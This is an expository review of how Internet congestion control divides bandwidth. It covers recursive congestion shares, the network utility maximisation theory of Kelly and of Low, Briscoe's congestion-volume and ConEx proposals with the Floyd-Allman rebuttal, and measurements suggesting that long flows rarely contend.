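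Suppose a network has a congested link to a larger network with a capacity of 12 units, and traffic from networks A and B competes for it. If A's agreement carries a weight of 2 and B's a weight of 1, A gets 8 units and B gets 4. The router then divides A's 8 units among A's own customers. If customer X has a weight of 3 and customer Y a weight of 1, X gets 6 units and Y gets 2. X gains nothing by switching to a more aggressive congestion control algorithm. The shares apply only during congestion, and anyone may use capacity that others leave idle.

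In Brown and colleagues' 2020 version, the router would have applied only the weights of A and B, so X and Y would still have competed for A's 8 units through their algorithms. The 2024 version applies the weights at every level. It also takes receivers' agreements into account, because money flows from both ends of a path towards the large networks in the middle. Once packets head down towards the receiver, the receiver's agreements determine the shares. This stops a content company from paying a provider to favour its own traffic on a customer's line.

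RCS also has a better definition of a single sender. It counts each paying customer's connection to a network as one sender, so a customer can't get a larger share by opening more flows. The customer decides how to divide its share among its own flows.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a sender could gain by committing to an aggressive rate and forcing the others to adapt. In 18,723 randomly generated networks with 40 traffic streams each, only 68 of almost 750,000 streams could gain this way. No stream could in 2,897 networks sampled from data on real commercial relationships, although their link capacities and weights were invented.

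They then emulated small networks in which each stream ran Reno, CUBIC or BBR, chosen at random. With FIFO routers, some streams starved, and one got up to about fifteen times its intended share. Ordinary fair queuing made a stream's bandwidth largely independent of its algorithm but did not divide bandwidth according to the paid shares. RCS did both.

Partial adoption helped in a further test, which followed a single stream through four networks over repeated runs. The test compared the stream's bandwidth with what it would get if every network used RCS. The median difference was 51% when no network used RCS, 17% when one of the four networks on the path did, and 7% when all four did. Streams elsewhere could still be far from their intended shares.

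These results assume that every algorithm is "reasonable", meaning it uses the available bandwidth and avoids persistent, significant loss. Under RCS, senders therefore don't have to imitate TCP, but they must still slow down when the network keeps dropping their packets. Floyd and Fall's simulations show that a sender that ignores such losses can waste even a share it has paid for. Brown and colleagues regard denial-of-service attacks as the only realistic case of persistent heavy loss, and operators already spend heavily to defend against them.

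In its purest form, RCS would also need a queue for every customer with an Internet connection, which means millions of queues on some routers. One manufacturer told Brown and colleagues in confidence that it would soon sell routers with almost half a million queues. Brown and colleagues proposed ways to reduce the number needed but had not tested them at Internet scale.

Providers would also need a reason to install it. In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that they were "at a loss" about incentives for deployment. By 2024 they argued that a provider could start alone by selling its customers larger congestion shares, and could then agree with neighbouring networks to honour each other's shares. They acknowledged that shares strictly proportional to payment would be inequitable, and suggested that operators could set a minimum and maximum share.

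## The view that restrained senders solve a shared optimisation problem

With RCS or fair queuing, the routers divide the capacity. In the late 1990s, several researchers asked how capacity is divided when routers only signal congestion and senders adjust their rates in response. They found that senders who follow a suitable rule jointly solve an optimisation problem, even though no sender knows the capacity of the links or who else uses them. In this theory, the loss rate acts as a congestion price.

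Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that senders using generalised versions of AIMD solve a shared optimisation problem. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, approached the same problem by having links set prices and senders respond to them.

### Utilities, capacities and prices

Each sender *s* has a utility function *Uₛ*, which gives the value of sending at rate *xₛ*. Utility rises with the rate, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. This fits a file transfer better than a phone call, which needs a certain rate and gains little from more. Each link *l* has a capacity *cₗ*, and *yₗ* is the combined rate of the flows that cross it. The problem is to

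maximize *U*₁(*x*₁) + … + *Uₙ*(*xₙ*), with *yₗ* ≤ *cₗ* on every link

A central planner would have to know every utility function and coordinate all the senders at once. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for such problems, replaces each capacity limit with a price *pₗ* for exceeding it:

*L* = Σ *Uₛ*(*xₛ*) − Σ *pₗ*(*yₗ* − *cₗ*)

Each flow faces the price of every link it crosses. If *qₛ* is the sum of the prices on sender *s*'s path, the same expression becomes

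*L* = Σ [*Uₛ*(*xₛ*) − *qₛxₛ*] + Σ *pₗcₗ*

Each bracket contains only one sender's rate, so each sender can maximize its own bracket without information about the others. It does so by choosing the rate at which a little more speed is worth exactly what it costs. Each link, meanwhile, raises its price when demand exceeds capacity and lowers it when capacity is idle:

sender: choose *xₛ* so that *Uₛ*′(*xₛ*) = *qₛ*

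link: *pₗ* ← max(0, *pₗ* + γ(*yₗ* − *cₗ*))

Suppose two senders with utility log *x* share a link of capacity 1. Each sends at rate 1/*p*, where *p* is the price. At a price of 1, they send 2 units in total, twice what the link can carry. With γ = 0.5, the price rises to 1.5, then 1.67, 1.77 and 1.83, and approaches 2, where each sender uses half the link.

Low and Lapsley proved that the rates approach the joint optimum from any starting point if the step size γ is small enough. This is true even when senders and links act at different times and on old information, as long as the gaps between updates are bounded. The proof assumes that the capacities and the set of senders stay fixed, though a prototype also converged when conditions changed slowly.

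The basic version couldn't run on the Internet, because senders would have to report their rates to the links, and links their prices to the senders. But existing signals convey some of this information. A queue grows at a rate of *yₗ* − *cₗ*, just as the price does in the link's rule, so queueing delay can serve as a price that nobody has to calculate. A sender that measures its round-trip time observes the sum of these delays along its path. Loss can also serve as a price if routers drop a larger fraction of packets as load rises. When loss rates are small, the chance of losing a packet somewhere on a path is roughly the sum of the chances at each link.

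Kelly, Maulloo and Tan's sender works more like TCP. It increases its rate steadily and decreases it in proportion to the congestion signals it receives:

d*x*/d*t* = κ(*w* − *xq*)

The constant κ sets the speed of adjustment and *w* is the sender's weight. The rate stops changing at *x* = *w*/*q*, which is also the best choice for a sender with utility *w* log *x*. This version gives each link a cost that rises with its load, instead of a fixed capacity. Kelly's *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* restates the proof that total utility minus these costs keeps rising until the rates reach its single maximum.

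### Two links and three flows

The best allocation depends on the utility function. Suppose two links of capacity 1 lie end to end. A long flow crosses both, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow gets *x*, each short flow can have 1 − *x*.

| Objective | Utility | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput | *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | log *x* | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
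| TCP-like, equal round trips | −1/*x* | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min fairness | limiting case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Each unit of long-flow traffic displaces two units of short-flow traffic. If the long flow sends at rate *x*, total throughput is 2 − *x*, which is highest when the long flow gets nothing.

Under logarithmic utility, the senders maximize log *x* + 2 log(1 − *x*). Setting the slope to zero gives 1/*x* = 2/(1 − *x*), so the long flow's rate, *x*, is 1/3. Each link has a price of 1.5, at which a short flow sends 2/3. The long flow faces a total price of 3 and sends less because it uses scarce capacity on both links.

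Kelly calls an allocation proportionally fair if no move to another feasible allocation would produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. The max-min allocation of one half each is not proportionally fair, because moving to the proportionally fair allocation cuts the long flow's rate by a third but raises each short flow's rate by a third. Max-min fairness rules out the same move because it reduces the smallest share.

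The TCP-like utility leads to 1/*x*² = 2/(1 − *x*)², and the long flow gets 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41.

All four cases belong to one family, called alpha fairness, which Wang (2005), in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*, uses to compare fairness with throughput:

*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log *x* when α = 1

In the two-link example, the long flow gets 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)), which is 1/3 at α = 1 and 0.41 at α = 2. It falls towards 0 as α approaches 0 and rises towards 1/2 as α grows without limit. A higher α always lowers total throughput in this example, and many researchers had assumed that greater fairness does so in every network. Wang found networks where a fairer allocation raises total throughput, and others where adding capacity lowers it.

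The senders can solve the problem for any α above zero, so the mathematics doesn't determine which allocation is fair, and somebody has to decide that by choosing the utility function.

### The utility that TCP implies

Jacobson and Karels did not write their code to maximize a utility function, but Kelly worked out which one it implies. Kelly's model of TCP leads to the same formula as that of Mathis and colleagues, but with a constant of √2 instead of 1.22. A flow with round-trip time *T* and loss rate *p* sends, in packets per second,

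*x* = √2/(*T*√*p*)

If the loss rate is the price, the sender's rule *U*′(*x*) = *p* gives *U*′(*x*) = 2/(*T*²*x*²), and therefore

*U*(*x*) = −2/(*T*²*x*)

TCP senders thus behave as if they had agreed on α = 2, but with each flow's utility divided by the square of its round-trip time, so a flow with twice the round-trip time counts for a quarter as much. In the two-link example, the long flow gets 0.41 only if all round-trip times are equal. If its round-trip time is twice the others', which is plausible for a path with twice as many links, it gets 0.26, less than under proportional fairness. The joint optimum therefore favours flows with short round-trip times, although round-trip time depends on distance and queues, not on the value of the data.

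Kelly notes that a sender could remove this bias by multiplying its additive increase by the square of its round-trip time, but that this may make the network unstable when feedback is delayed. Wang found that standard TCP (Reno) with RED routers also becomes unstable as delays grow, and as links get faster. The rates can then swing around the optimum without settling there.

### Senders who overstate their needs

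The senders jointly maximise the total of the utilities that their software acts on, which may differ from their owners' real utilities. Suppose the three flows in the example have logarithmic utilities, and the owner of one short flow changes its software to act as if its utility were four times as large. The short flows then have weights of 4 and 1, and the long flow gets 1/(1 + 4 + 1), or 1/6, which is half its previous rate. Both short flows rise from 2/3 to 5/6, the unaltered one because the long flow now leaves more room on its link.

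Such a change is easy to make. MulTCP, a research version of TCP that Kelly analysed, has a parameter *m* that makes one flow behave much like *m* flows. Opening several connections has a similar effect. Ferragut and Paganini (2015), in *Network Resource Allocation for Users With Multiple Connections*, define utility by each user's total rate across connections, and show that users can reach the best allocation by adjusting how many connections they open. But this result depends on users cooperating, so it moves the need for restraint from the connection to the user.

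Shakkottai and Srikant acknowledge in *Network Optimization and Control* (2007) that nearly all of their review assumes users who cooperate to maximize the network's utility. The theory therefore assumes the cooperation that an account of senders' restraint has to explain.

Kelly proposed charging users the price. A user pays *w* per second and receives a rate of *w*/*q*, so overstating a need costs money. A user who takes the price *q* as given chooses *w* to maximize *U*(*w*/*q*) − *w*, which again gives *U*′(*x*) = *q* and therefore the joint optimum. Kelly assumed that users ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable when there are many of them, but a large user might notice that its own demand raises the price.

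### The cost of anticipating the price

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, dropped that assumption. In their game, users bid for a link of capacity *C*, and each pays its bid and receives the same fraction of the link as its fraction of the total bids. The price of a unit is the total of the bids divided by *C*. A user who receives rate *d* and takes the price as given bids until *U*′(*d*) equals the price. One who anticipates the effect stops earlier, at

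*U*′(*d*) × (1 − *d*/*C*) = price

because a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity the user was already buying. For a user with 1% of the link, the difference is negligible. A user with half the link stops when another unit is still worth twice its price.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that total utility at the Nash equilibrium is at least 3/4 of the maximum, so anticipation reduces total utility by at most 25%. They first showed that straight-line utilities are the worst case. Their argument replaces each user's utility function with a line through zero that matches the function's slope at equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't move, because it depends only on those slopes, but the ratio of its total utility to the best possible total can only fall.

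They then looked for the worst set of lines. Let the capacity be 1 and the steepest slope be 1. The best outcome gives the whole link to the user with that slope, for a total of 1. At equilibrium this user gets only *d*. The rest of the link is worth least when a great many small users divide it, and the equilibrium condition then puts their slopes close to 1 − *d*. Total utility is

*d* + (1 − *d*)²

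which is smallest at *d* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. In this worst case, one user values capacity twice as much as a crowd of small users do, but buys only half the link to keep the price down. With only two users, the same calculation gives a worst loss of about 17%.

The proof requires at least two users, a fixed capacity, and smooth utility functions that rise with diminishing returns and are not negative at zero. Total utility is calculated without subtracting the users' payments. The bound also holds for a whole network if users bid separately for each link. On a link with spare capacity, users keep cutting their bids towards zero but receive nothing if nobody bids, so there may be no equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis solved this by letting users request capacity without paying when nobody else pays for that link.

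A TCP sender doesn't know which links it crosses, so it couldn't place such bids. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) proposes a simpler design that works end to end. Its efficiency loss is at most a third, provided each link's marginal cost rises linearly with load.

Shakkottai and Srikant call the optimisation framework "remarkably robust even to such gaming". The 25% bound supports this for users who pay what they bid, but a TCP sender that loses a packet pays nothing and only has to resend it. If weights are free, each user's best choice is the largest weight the software allows. This happens in Zhang and colleagues' connection game, where the price of anarchy had no upper bound until sending had a cost.

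### Senders who respond to different signals

Honest senders can also fail to reach a single optimum when one group responds to loss and the other to delay. A link with a large buffer may have long delays and few losses, while a link with a tiny buffer has many losses and almost no delay. The two groups therefore respond to different congestion signals from the same links, and Wang points out that neither signal is the Lagrange multiplier in the shared optimisation problem. Kelly showed that two groups can run different algorithms and still maximise one combined objective, as long as both respond to the same congestion marks.

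Wang proved that an equilibrium still exists under mild conditions, but there may be more than one. In an experiment on three links in a row, with some flows responding to loss and others to delay, the network shifted between two equilibria, each with different links congested. If delay is the same fixed multiple of loss on every link, the senders still reach a single optimum that maximizes total utility, though with altered weights. Some small networks, such as the one with two links and three flows, also have only one equilibrium regardless of which signals the flows respond to.

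Tang and Andrew, in *Game Theory for Heterogeneous Flow Control*, found that Reno can have the same problem on its own. It responds to both signals, slowing down after losses and when queues lengthen its round trips. Their example has three links in a row. The outer two carry 100 Mbps and have buffers for 1,000 packets, while the middle one has no buffer. Two flows, each with a round trip of 3 milliseconds before queueing, cross the middle link and one outer link. Two others, with round trips of 100 milliseconds, cross all three.

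If the outer links are congested, a full buffer adds about 120 milliseconds to the short round trips. This slows those flows so much that the middle link never fills. If the middle link is congested, no long queues form, but packet losses there slow the flows and leave the outer links with spare capacity. Both states are possible when the middle link has between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the capacity of an outer one. The same computers with the same software can then get different rates, depending on which links filled up first.

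CUBIC responds to packet loss and BBR responds to estimates of bandwidth and delay, so the theory of a single optimum gives no general guarantee about a network that carries both.

### Coordination and cooperation

The theory gives the best mathematical support for calling the Internet a working example of cooperation among machines. Under the right conditions, senders that exchange no messages with one another can provably divide a whole network's capacity in an orderly way, using only signals from their own paths.

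Senders can solve a shared optimisation problem without cooperating in any stronger sense. Kelly compares the network to an electrical circuit, where electrons move at random but the currents through the resistors minimise the heat produced. The electrons solve an optimisation problem too, but they don't hold back for one another's sake. Kelly also points out that, unlike electrons, computers follow rules that engineers choose. Any cooperation therefore lies in the choice of rules, which the theory takes as given.

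The theory does help to measure how much a sender gives up by holding back. Nobody charges a TCP sender the congestion price, so a sender that slows down in response to it leaves capacity that it could have taken for free. In the two-link example with logarithmic utilities, the short flow that keeps its weight at 1 instead of 4 gives up a sixth of a link. The long flow gains that sixth, though the two flows' owners may never meet.

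## The view that fairness should count congestion caused

Standard TCP and per-flow fair queuing both aim for roughly equal rates among flows that share a bottleneck. Bob Briscoe, then at the British telecommunications company BT, rejected this standard in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007). He argued that one cannot judge fairness by comparing flow rates, and that users should be accountable for the congestion they cause to others.

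### Equal flows and unequal people

Briscoe objected that a flow is only a transfer between two programs, so it can't have a claim to equal treatment as a person, company or institution can. He compared equal flow rates to handing out food rations in equal-sized boxes without checking how many boxes each person takes or how often. A user can get more than others by opening more flows or keeping them open longer, even when every flow has the same rate.

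Duration matters because TCP and fair queuing divide capacity afresh at each moment. Briscoe imagined a refugee camp where loaves arrive one at a time and each is divided equally among the people in the queue. If one person stands in every queue while others come and go, equal pieces are no longer obviously fair. That person may be needy or greedy, and nobody can tell which without a record of past queues. Routers keep no such record of users, and doing so would be very hard because traffic from almost anyone in the world may cross them.

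A flow's rate also doesn't measure what a user gains or what others lose. One bit of a text message may be worth ten billion times as much to its sender as one bit of video. A fast flow delays no one when the link is idle, but even a slow flow may delay many people on a crowded link. Briscoe thought that a network could ignore the benefits to users, which are private and hard to measure, and hold people responsible only for the harm they cause others.

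### Congestion-volume

Briscoe's measure of cost is congestion-volume, the data a user sends, weighted by the congestion level at the time:

congestion-volume = sum over time of (rate × congestion level × duration)

The congestion level is the fraction of traffic that the network drops or marks. Suppose two users send at 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a 450-kilobit-per-second line for half a second. The line must drop 50 of every 500 bits, so the congestion level is 10%, and the users' congestion-volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits. Briscoe, Woundy and Cooper (2012) point out in *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts and Use Cases* that a network can measure congestion-volume without this arithmetic, by counting the bytes of each user's traffic that routers drop or mark.

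A gigabyte has a congestion-volume of 10 MB if sent when routers mark 1% of traffic, but only 0.1 MB if sent when they mark 0.01%. A user can therefore reduce the congestion they cause others a hundredfold by waiting for a quieter time.

In a simplified example, a light user opens one flow for ten minutes in the evening and a heavy user runs fifty flows all day. Every flow gets 1 Mbps, and the congestion level is 1% for four evening hours and 0.01% for the other twenty.

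| | Data sent | Congestion-volume |
|---|---|---|
| Light user, ten minutes in the evening | 75 MB | 0.75 MB |
| Heavy user, all day | 540 GB | 945 MB |
| Heavy user, pausing for the four evening hours | 450 GB | 45 MB |

By the standard of equal flow rates, both users behave perfectly, because all 51 flows have the same rate. By Briscoe's standard, the heavy user causes 1,260 times as much congestion as the light one. If the heavy user paused in the evening, 95% of that congestion would disappear, but only a sixth of the data. The heavy user would get no credit for pausing under an equal-rate standard.

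If Briscoe is right, the fact that flows follow congestion control is poor evidence that users restrain themselves. The heavy user's fifty flows may all halve their windows after every loss and still use 98% of the capacity that the two users share.

Congestion-volume can also distinguish two flows that have the same average rate. Suppose congestion alternates between 0.1% and 1%, staying at each level for 100 seconds. A steady video stream sends at 2 Mbps throughout, while a responsive flow sends at 3 Mbps when congestion is low and 1 Mbps when it is high. Both send 400 megabits in each 200-second cycle, but the steady stream causes 2.2 megabits of congestion-volume and the responsive flow only 1.3. Briscoe therefore criticized TCP-friendly algorithms that match TCP's average rate but react more slowly.

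Unequal rates can also save time. In *Per-Flow Scheduling and the End-to-End Argument* (2019), Briscoe describes a long transfer that gives way to short ones. Suppose a 6,000-megabit download shares a 10 Mbps link with ten short transfers of 10 megabits each, which arrive one at a time. With equal rates, each short transfer takes two seconds. If the download pauses for them, each takes one second. The download finishes after 610 seconds in both cases, because the link carries the same total amount of data.

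### An allowance for congestion

Kelly had proposed charging users for the congestion they cause, but customers dislike unpredictable bills. Briscoe wanted providers to keep flat monthly fees and limit the congestion each fee covers. But a sender's own provider can't see this congestion, because packets enter the network before they reach a queue, and the marks they collect are visible only further along the path.

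Briscoe and his colleagues had published a solution called re-feedback in 2005. The sender learns about congestion from the receiver anyway, so it can write that information into the headers of its next packets. A version called re-ECN built on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), the standard that lets routers mark packets instead of dropping them. The mechanism works as follows:

1. A congested router marks or drops some of a user's packets.
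2. The receiver reports this to the sender, as TCP receivers already do for losses.
3. The sender declares the same amount of congestion in the headers of later packets, where every network on the path can read it.
4. The user's provider deducts the declared congestion from the user's allowance.
5. If the allowance runs out, the provider delays or drops some of that user's traffic.

The allowance works like a bucket that fills with tokens at a constant rate. Each declared byte of congestion uses one token, and other bytes use none. If the heavy user in the example had a full bucket of 100 MB, refilled at 100 MB a day, fifty flows in the evening would empty it in about 27 minutes, but the same flows at quieter times would never empty it. The light user would use very little of the same allowance.

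Networks could also use the declarations to hold one another responsible for congestion. If packets arriving at a border carry a declaration of 1% congestion for the whole path and marks showing 0.3% so far, the remaining 0.7% lies ahead, and the receiving network could charge its neighbour for it. Briscoe argued that a fixed fairness rule would then be unnecessary inside each organisation. A university, for example, could give every student the same allowance while paying for the congestion they cause elsewhere.

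Users would have a reason to declare too little congestion, because what they declare comes out of their allowance. *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts, Abstract Mechanism, and Requirements* (Mathis and Briscoe, 2015) calls robust auditing the most critical part of the design. An auditor near the receiver compares the declared congestion with the marks that packets have collected, and slows traffic that has declared too little. A new flow has no feedback to declare, so its sender must start with some credit, which also comes out of the allowance.

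This audit works better for marks than for losses. A device can count marked packets, but it can't always detect a missing packet, especially if the packet took another route or the traffic is encrypted. Mathis and Briscoe did not believe that losses could, in general, be audited with full accuracy.

### What became of the proposal

The IETF set up the Congestion Exposure (ConEx) working group in June 2010. Its charter, in the IETF's *Concluded WG Congestion Exposure (conex)*, limited it to experimental specifications for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, and excluded billing for congestion. The group could propose further work once its mechanism had "seen adoption" and proven useful.

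The group closed in January 2016. It produced five documents, three Informational and two Experimental, the last published that May. In the closing notice, IETF's *WG Action* (2016), the responsible director hoped to see experimental results from operational networks. The 2014 draft of the original re-ECN design, *Re-ECN* by Briscoe, Jacquet and colleagues, had already given its intended status as "Historic".

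One likely reason is that senders and networks each had to wait for the other. A sender gains nothing by declaring congestion until some network rewards it for doing so, and a network can't reward senders who don't declare any. Briscoe and colleagues recognised this problem and hoped that the developers of background-transfer software would be the first to declare congestion, since a congestion allowance would favour programs that yield when others need capacity. They also asked whether the scheme would still be useful if networks were slow to adopt ECN.

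Part of the idea survives in cable networks. *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency* (Briscoe and White, 2026) describes an algorithm that protects L4S's short queue by giving each flow a score. When a packet arrives, its flow's score rises by the packet's size multiplied by the current marking probability. The score also falls at a constant rate, equivalent by default to about 4 Mbps of marked traffic, so a flow with a tenth of its packets marked could send at up to 40 Mbps without its score rising. The algorithm protects other traffic from delay. But because it scores flows separately and discards each score soon after the flow stops building a queue, it does not measure the congestion each customer causes over a day or a month.

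### The defence of equal flow rates

Briscoe ended the 2007 paper by challenging someone to defend flow-rate fairness. In *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, Floyd and Allman (2008) said they were not attempting a rebuttal, but they gave reasons for keeping flow-rate fairness. They called rough equality of rates an appropriate goal for ordinary traffic, without arguing that it was optimal, and compared it to democracy, which Churchill described as the worst form of government except for all the others.

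Floyd and Allman defended roughly equal rates mainly on practical grounds. Senders can produce such rates on their own, without new equipment in routers or any accounting of congestion between companies. The arrangement had carried email, web pages, audio and video for twenty years, and it gave all users a reasonable chance of some bandwidth. Floyd and Allman knew of no reports of frequent congestion collapse or of "intolerable unfairness".

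They also rejected the lesson of the bread queue, at least for ordinary traffic. A user who keeps a connection open for ten hours may get the same average rate while connected as one who keeps it open for ten minutes, and pay about the same price, which they wrote "seems acceptable to us."

Briscoe argued that a worldwide network must be able to work on the principle that "you get what you pay for". Floyd and Allman replied that the debate over network neutrality showed no consensus for this. Maximising total utility may favour the rich if the network measures utility by willingness to pay. In a crowded network, users with more money could starve those with less. Briscoe answered that governments and other organisations could subsidise their members within the system, but somebody would have to pay for the subsidy.

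In *why fair sharing?*, a post to an Internet research mailing list, Antonov (2007) objected on economic grounds that providers maximise profit, so they care which customers are most profitable as well as what each one costs. A provider might therefore choose not to enforce a congestion allowance against a customer it wanted to keep.

Floyd and Allman's defence of equal flow rates is stronger on feasibility than on fairness. They expected re-ECN to be difficult to deploy because it needed marking in routers, policing at both ends of a connection and new contracts between providers. The fate of ConEx is consistent with that forecast. But they conceded that users could game equal flow rates, and that engineers did not agree on what should count as a flow. Windows XP Home allowed five simultaneous peer-to-peer connections and Windows XP Pro allowed ten, so one user's limit could be double another's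 for reasons unrelated to congestion.

Looking back in 2019, Briscoe offered a partial compromise, in which rates need to be roughly equal only when congestion is high. He thought designers of congestion control were converging on this view, but that it would be presumptuous to call it accepted. By then he was arguing about how one household's flows should share its line, and did not question limits between customers.

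### Evidence that could decide between them

The two sides disagree about facts as well as about whether someone online for ten hours deserves a lower rate than someone online for ten minutes, which no measurement can settle. Floyd and Allman's claim that equal flow rates work tolerably implies that heavy users do little harm to light ones. A provider could check this by recording each customer's congestion-volume alongside the delays and losses that light users suffer at busy times. Briscoe's case would be strong if a few customers caused most of the congestion on shared links and this made light users' connections much slower.

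Such a study would have to separate shared congestion from self-inflicted congestion. Someone who fills their own access line with one large download also collects packet losses or congestion marks, but harms nobody outside the household. If most congestion is self-inflicted, a congestion allowance would mainly penalize people for slowing themselves down. Briscoe and colleagues listed this among the problems for experiments to resolve.

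A more direct test would compare congestion allowances with fair queuing and monthly data caps on similar parts of one network. Briscoe and colleagues argue that fair queuing favours heavy users over time because it ignores past use, and that data caps penalise traffic that causes no congestion. A trial could measure whether allowances give light users faster transfers without reducing the total data the network carries. It would also need to include users who try to cheat, for example by declaring congestion on only some of their packets.

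### Software that can multiply itself

A person rarely has a reason to appear as a thousand users, but a program can open a thousand connections in moments and gain bandwidth with each one, as in Zhang and colleagues' connection game. Under Briscoe's standard, splitting traffic across connections gains nothing. A program that sends 10 Mbps for an hour at a congestion level of 1% causes 45 MB of congestion-volume, whether it uses one connection or a thousand. If the extra connections let it send faster, its congestion-volume rises too.

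Users can also evade rules that group flows by address. Briscoe described three pairs of computers that relay parts of one another's traffic, so that their three transfers cross the bottleneck as nine flows between different addresses. A fourth pair sends its traffic directly and has only one flow. If all ten flows get equal rates, each cooperating pair gets 30% of the link and the fourth pair gets 10%.

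A program can also abandon an identity once it has a bad record, which Briscoe called whitewashing. A sender might understate its congestion until an auditor catches it, then continue under a new flow identifier. Mathis and Briscoe proposed that auditors treat all flows that have never declared congestion or credit as one misbehaving group. A new flow would have to use some of its user's allowance to get a record of its own.

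The allowance must therefore belong to something that software can't easily create. Briscoe wanted to attach it to people, businesses and institutions, and the ConEx design attaches it to whoever has the contract with the network. Sergey Gorinsky, quoted in Wroclawski's *why fair sharing?* (2007), agreed that fairness should concern the humans behind the traffic, but thought this would require a very different network architecture. If a provider gave every new account a free allowance, a program that could open accounts would get around the limit as easily as one that opens flows. With a paid subscription, ten thousand programs behind one contract would have to share one allowance, and their owner would have a reason to make them yield to one another.

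## The view that senders now seldom compete

Briscoe and his critics argued about how competing flows should share a link. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) asked how often flows compete at all. They conjectured that there are no longer any common situations in which competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) is the main factor deciding how much bandwidth a flow gets. If they are right, voluntary congestion control may have lasted partly because senders seldom had to compete for bandwidth.

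Brown and colleagues distinguish this competition, which they call contention, from congestion. Contention requires two long-running flows to have their bottleneck at the same link and share a queue there. Their algorithms then determine how they split the capacity. Congestion can occur without contention, as when thousands of short web transfers overload a link. A queue forms and the router drops packets, but each transfer ends before its algorithm can have much effect on its share.

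### Why flows may seldom meet

Most flows are short. Modern senders typically start with a window of about ten packets, so they can send a 14-kilobyte file before any acknowledgement returns. A 1-megabyte file needs about 685 packets. If the network drops no packets, the transfer takes seven round trips and never leaves slow start. AIMD takes several cycles to even out two flows' rates, and this transfer ends before the first cycle.

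Most of the content delivered to users is video, which needs only limited bandwidth. *Congestion Control at IETF 123* (Huston, 2025) cites estimates that put video's share between 65% and more than 80%. Even video game streaming, which Brown and colleagues call the most aggressive form of video, uses only 20 to 30 Mbps, less than many home lines can carry. According to Huston, few if any applications on fast access networks try to move large volumes of data at high speed.

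Streaming video still arrives in bursts. A player fetches a few seconds of video as fast as it can, then pauses while the viewer watches. Suppose a 5 Mbps film arrives in four-second pieces of 20 megabits each. On a 100 Mbps line, each piece takes 0.2 seconds, and a second stream that fetches at unrelated times has about a one in ten chance of overlapping with it. On a 10 Mbps line, each piece takes two of every four seconds, so two streams would fill the line.

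Streaming companies can also smooth these bursts without giving up much. *Sammy* (2023) observes that video traffic becomes burstier as the Internet gets faster relative to video rates, and shows that senders can substantially reduce the effect. Huang (2025) told an IETF meeting that Netflix was coordinating its choice of video quality with congestion control, and that this made traffic less bursty and improved viewers' experience.

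Many flows also travel only a short way. Content companies cache popular material inside access providers' networks or connect to those networks directly. Brown and colleagues report that Google connects directly to networks that hold more than 60% of end users' address blocks. For much traffic, this leaves the subscriber's own line or home network as the only likely bottleneck. Since providers often cap each subscriber's bandwidth or isolate each subscriber's traffic, the flows that share that bottleneck mostly belong to one household.

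Finally, many providers try to keep their links to other networks below 60–70% of capacity by enlarging them before they fill. They have to keep doing this because traffic keeps growing. Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2025), in *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, collected public statistics from 472 Internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another, and found that traffic there grew by 49.2% over 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a link at 65% of capacity would reach 97% in two years without an upgrade.

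### Congestion between networks

*Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (2016) used data from access providers and found that most of their capacity for exchanging traffic with other networks had room to spare at peak times. The data were too aggregated to show whether particular links were full.

Dhamdhere, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring Persistent Interdomain Congestion*, measured individual links from outside. They placed probes inside eight large US broadband networks and regularly timed packets to the routers at both ends of each link. If the round trip to the far end took longer at the same hours every day and the round trip to the near end did not, a queue had probably formed on the link. Records from two providers agreed with the method's results on all 27 links checked.

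Between March 2016 and December 2017, Dhamdhere and colleagues found no widespread congestion on the links between networks. They recorded one observation per link per day and counted the link as congested that day if the queue lasted more than about an hour. For seven of the eight providers, under 5% of observations showed congestion, and for the eighth, Cox, 8.4% did. But some pairs of networks had severe congestion. Links between CenturyLink and Google were congested in 94% of observations, typically for five to ten hours a day during 13 of the months. On a link between Comcast and Tata in New York, average download speed fell from 26.8 to 7.9 Mbps when the link was congested.

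These delays could have come from competition between long flows or from many short and application-limited flows overwhelming the link. Brown and colleagues interpret the 2014 dispute between Netflix and Comcast as a case of overload. Total demand exceeded the capacity between the two companies, which solved the problem with a commercial agreement and a larger link. Brown and colleagues argue that individual flows' congestion control algorithms could not have mattered much, because video limits its own rate. This argument is less convincing for a link that is already overloaded. A player there fetches each piece of video at whatever rate its congestion control algorithm can get and may lower the picture quality to match, so a more aggressive algorithm could give its viewer a sharper picture while making other viewers' pictures worse.

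More recent evidence is also mixed. Mathis (2026), in *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale*, used speed tests from Measurement Lab (M-Lab), a public platform that spreads each provider's customers evenly across nearby servers in different networks. If a provider's customers get different speeds from different servers, the cause lies between the provider and the servers. In São Paulo in late November 2025, customers of Telefônica got almost identical results from all three servers, but customers of Claro did not. The difference between Claro's results for two of the servers suggested a congested link. Claro's tests to the third server had a sharp ceiling at 100 Mbps, which Mathis attributed to a device that limits each flow separately, since competing traffic would have blurred the ceiling.

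Sundaresan, Lee and colleagues (2017) found in *Challenges in Inferring Internet Congestion Using Throughput Measurements* that M-Lab's servers could not test 79–90% of the connections between networks on the paths from US providers to popular web content.

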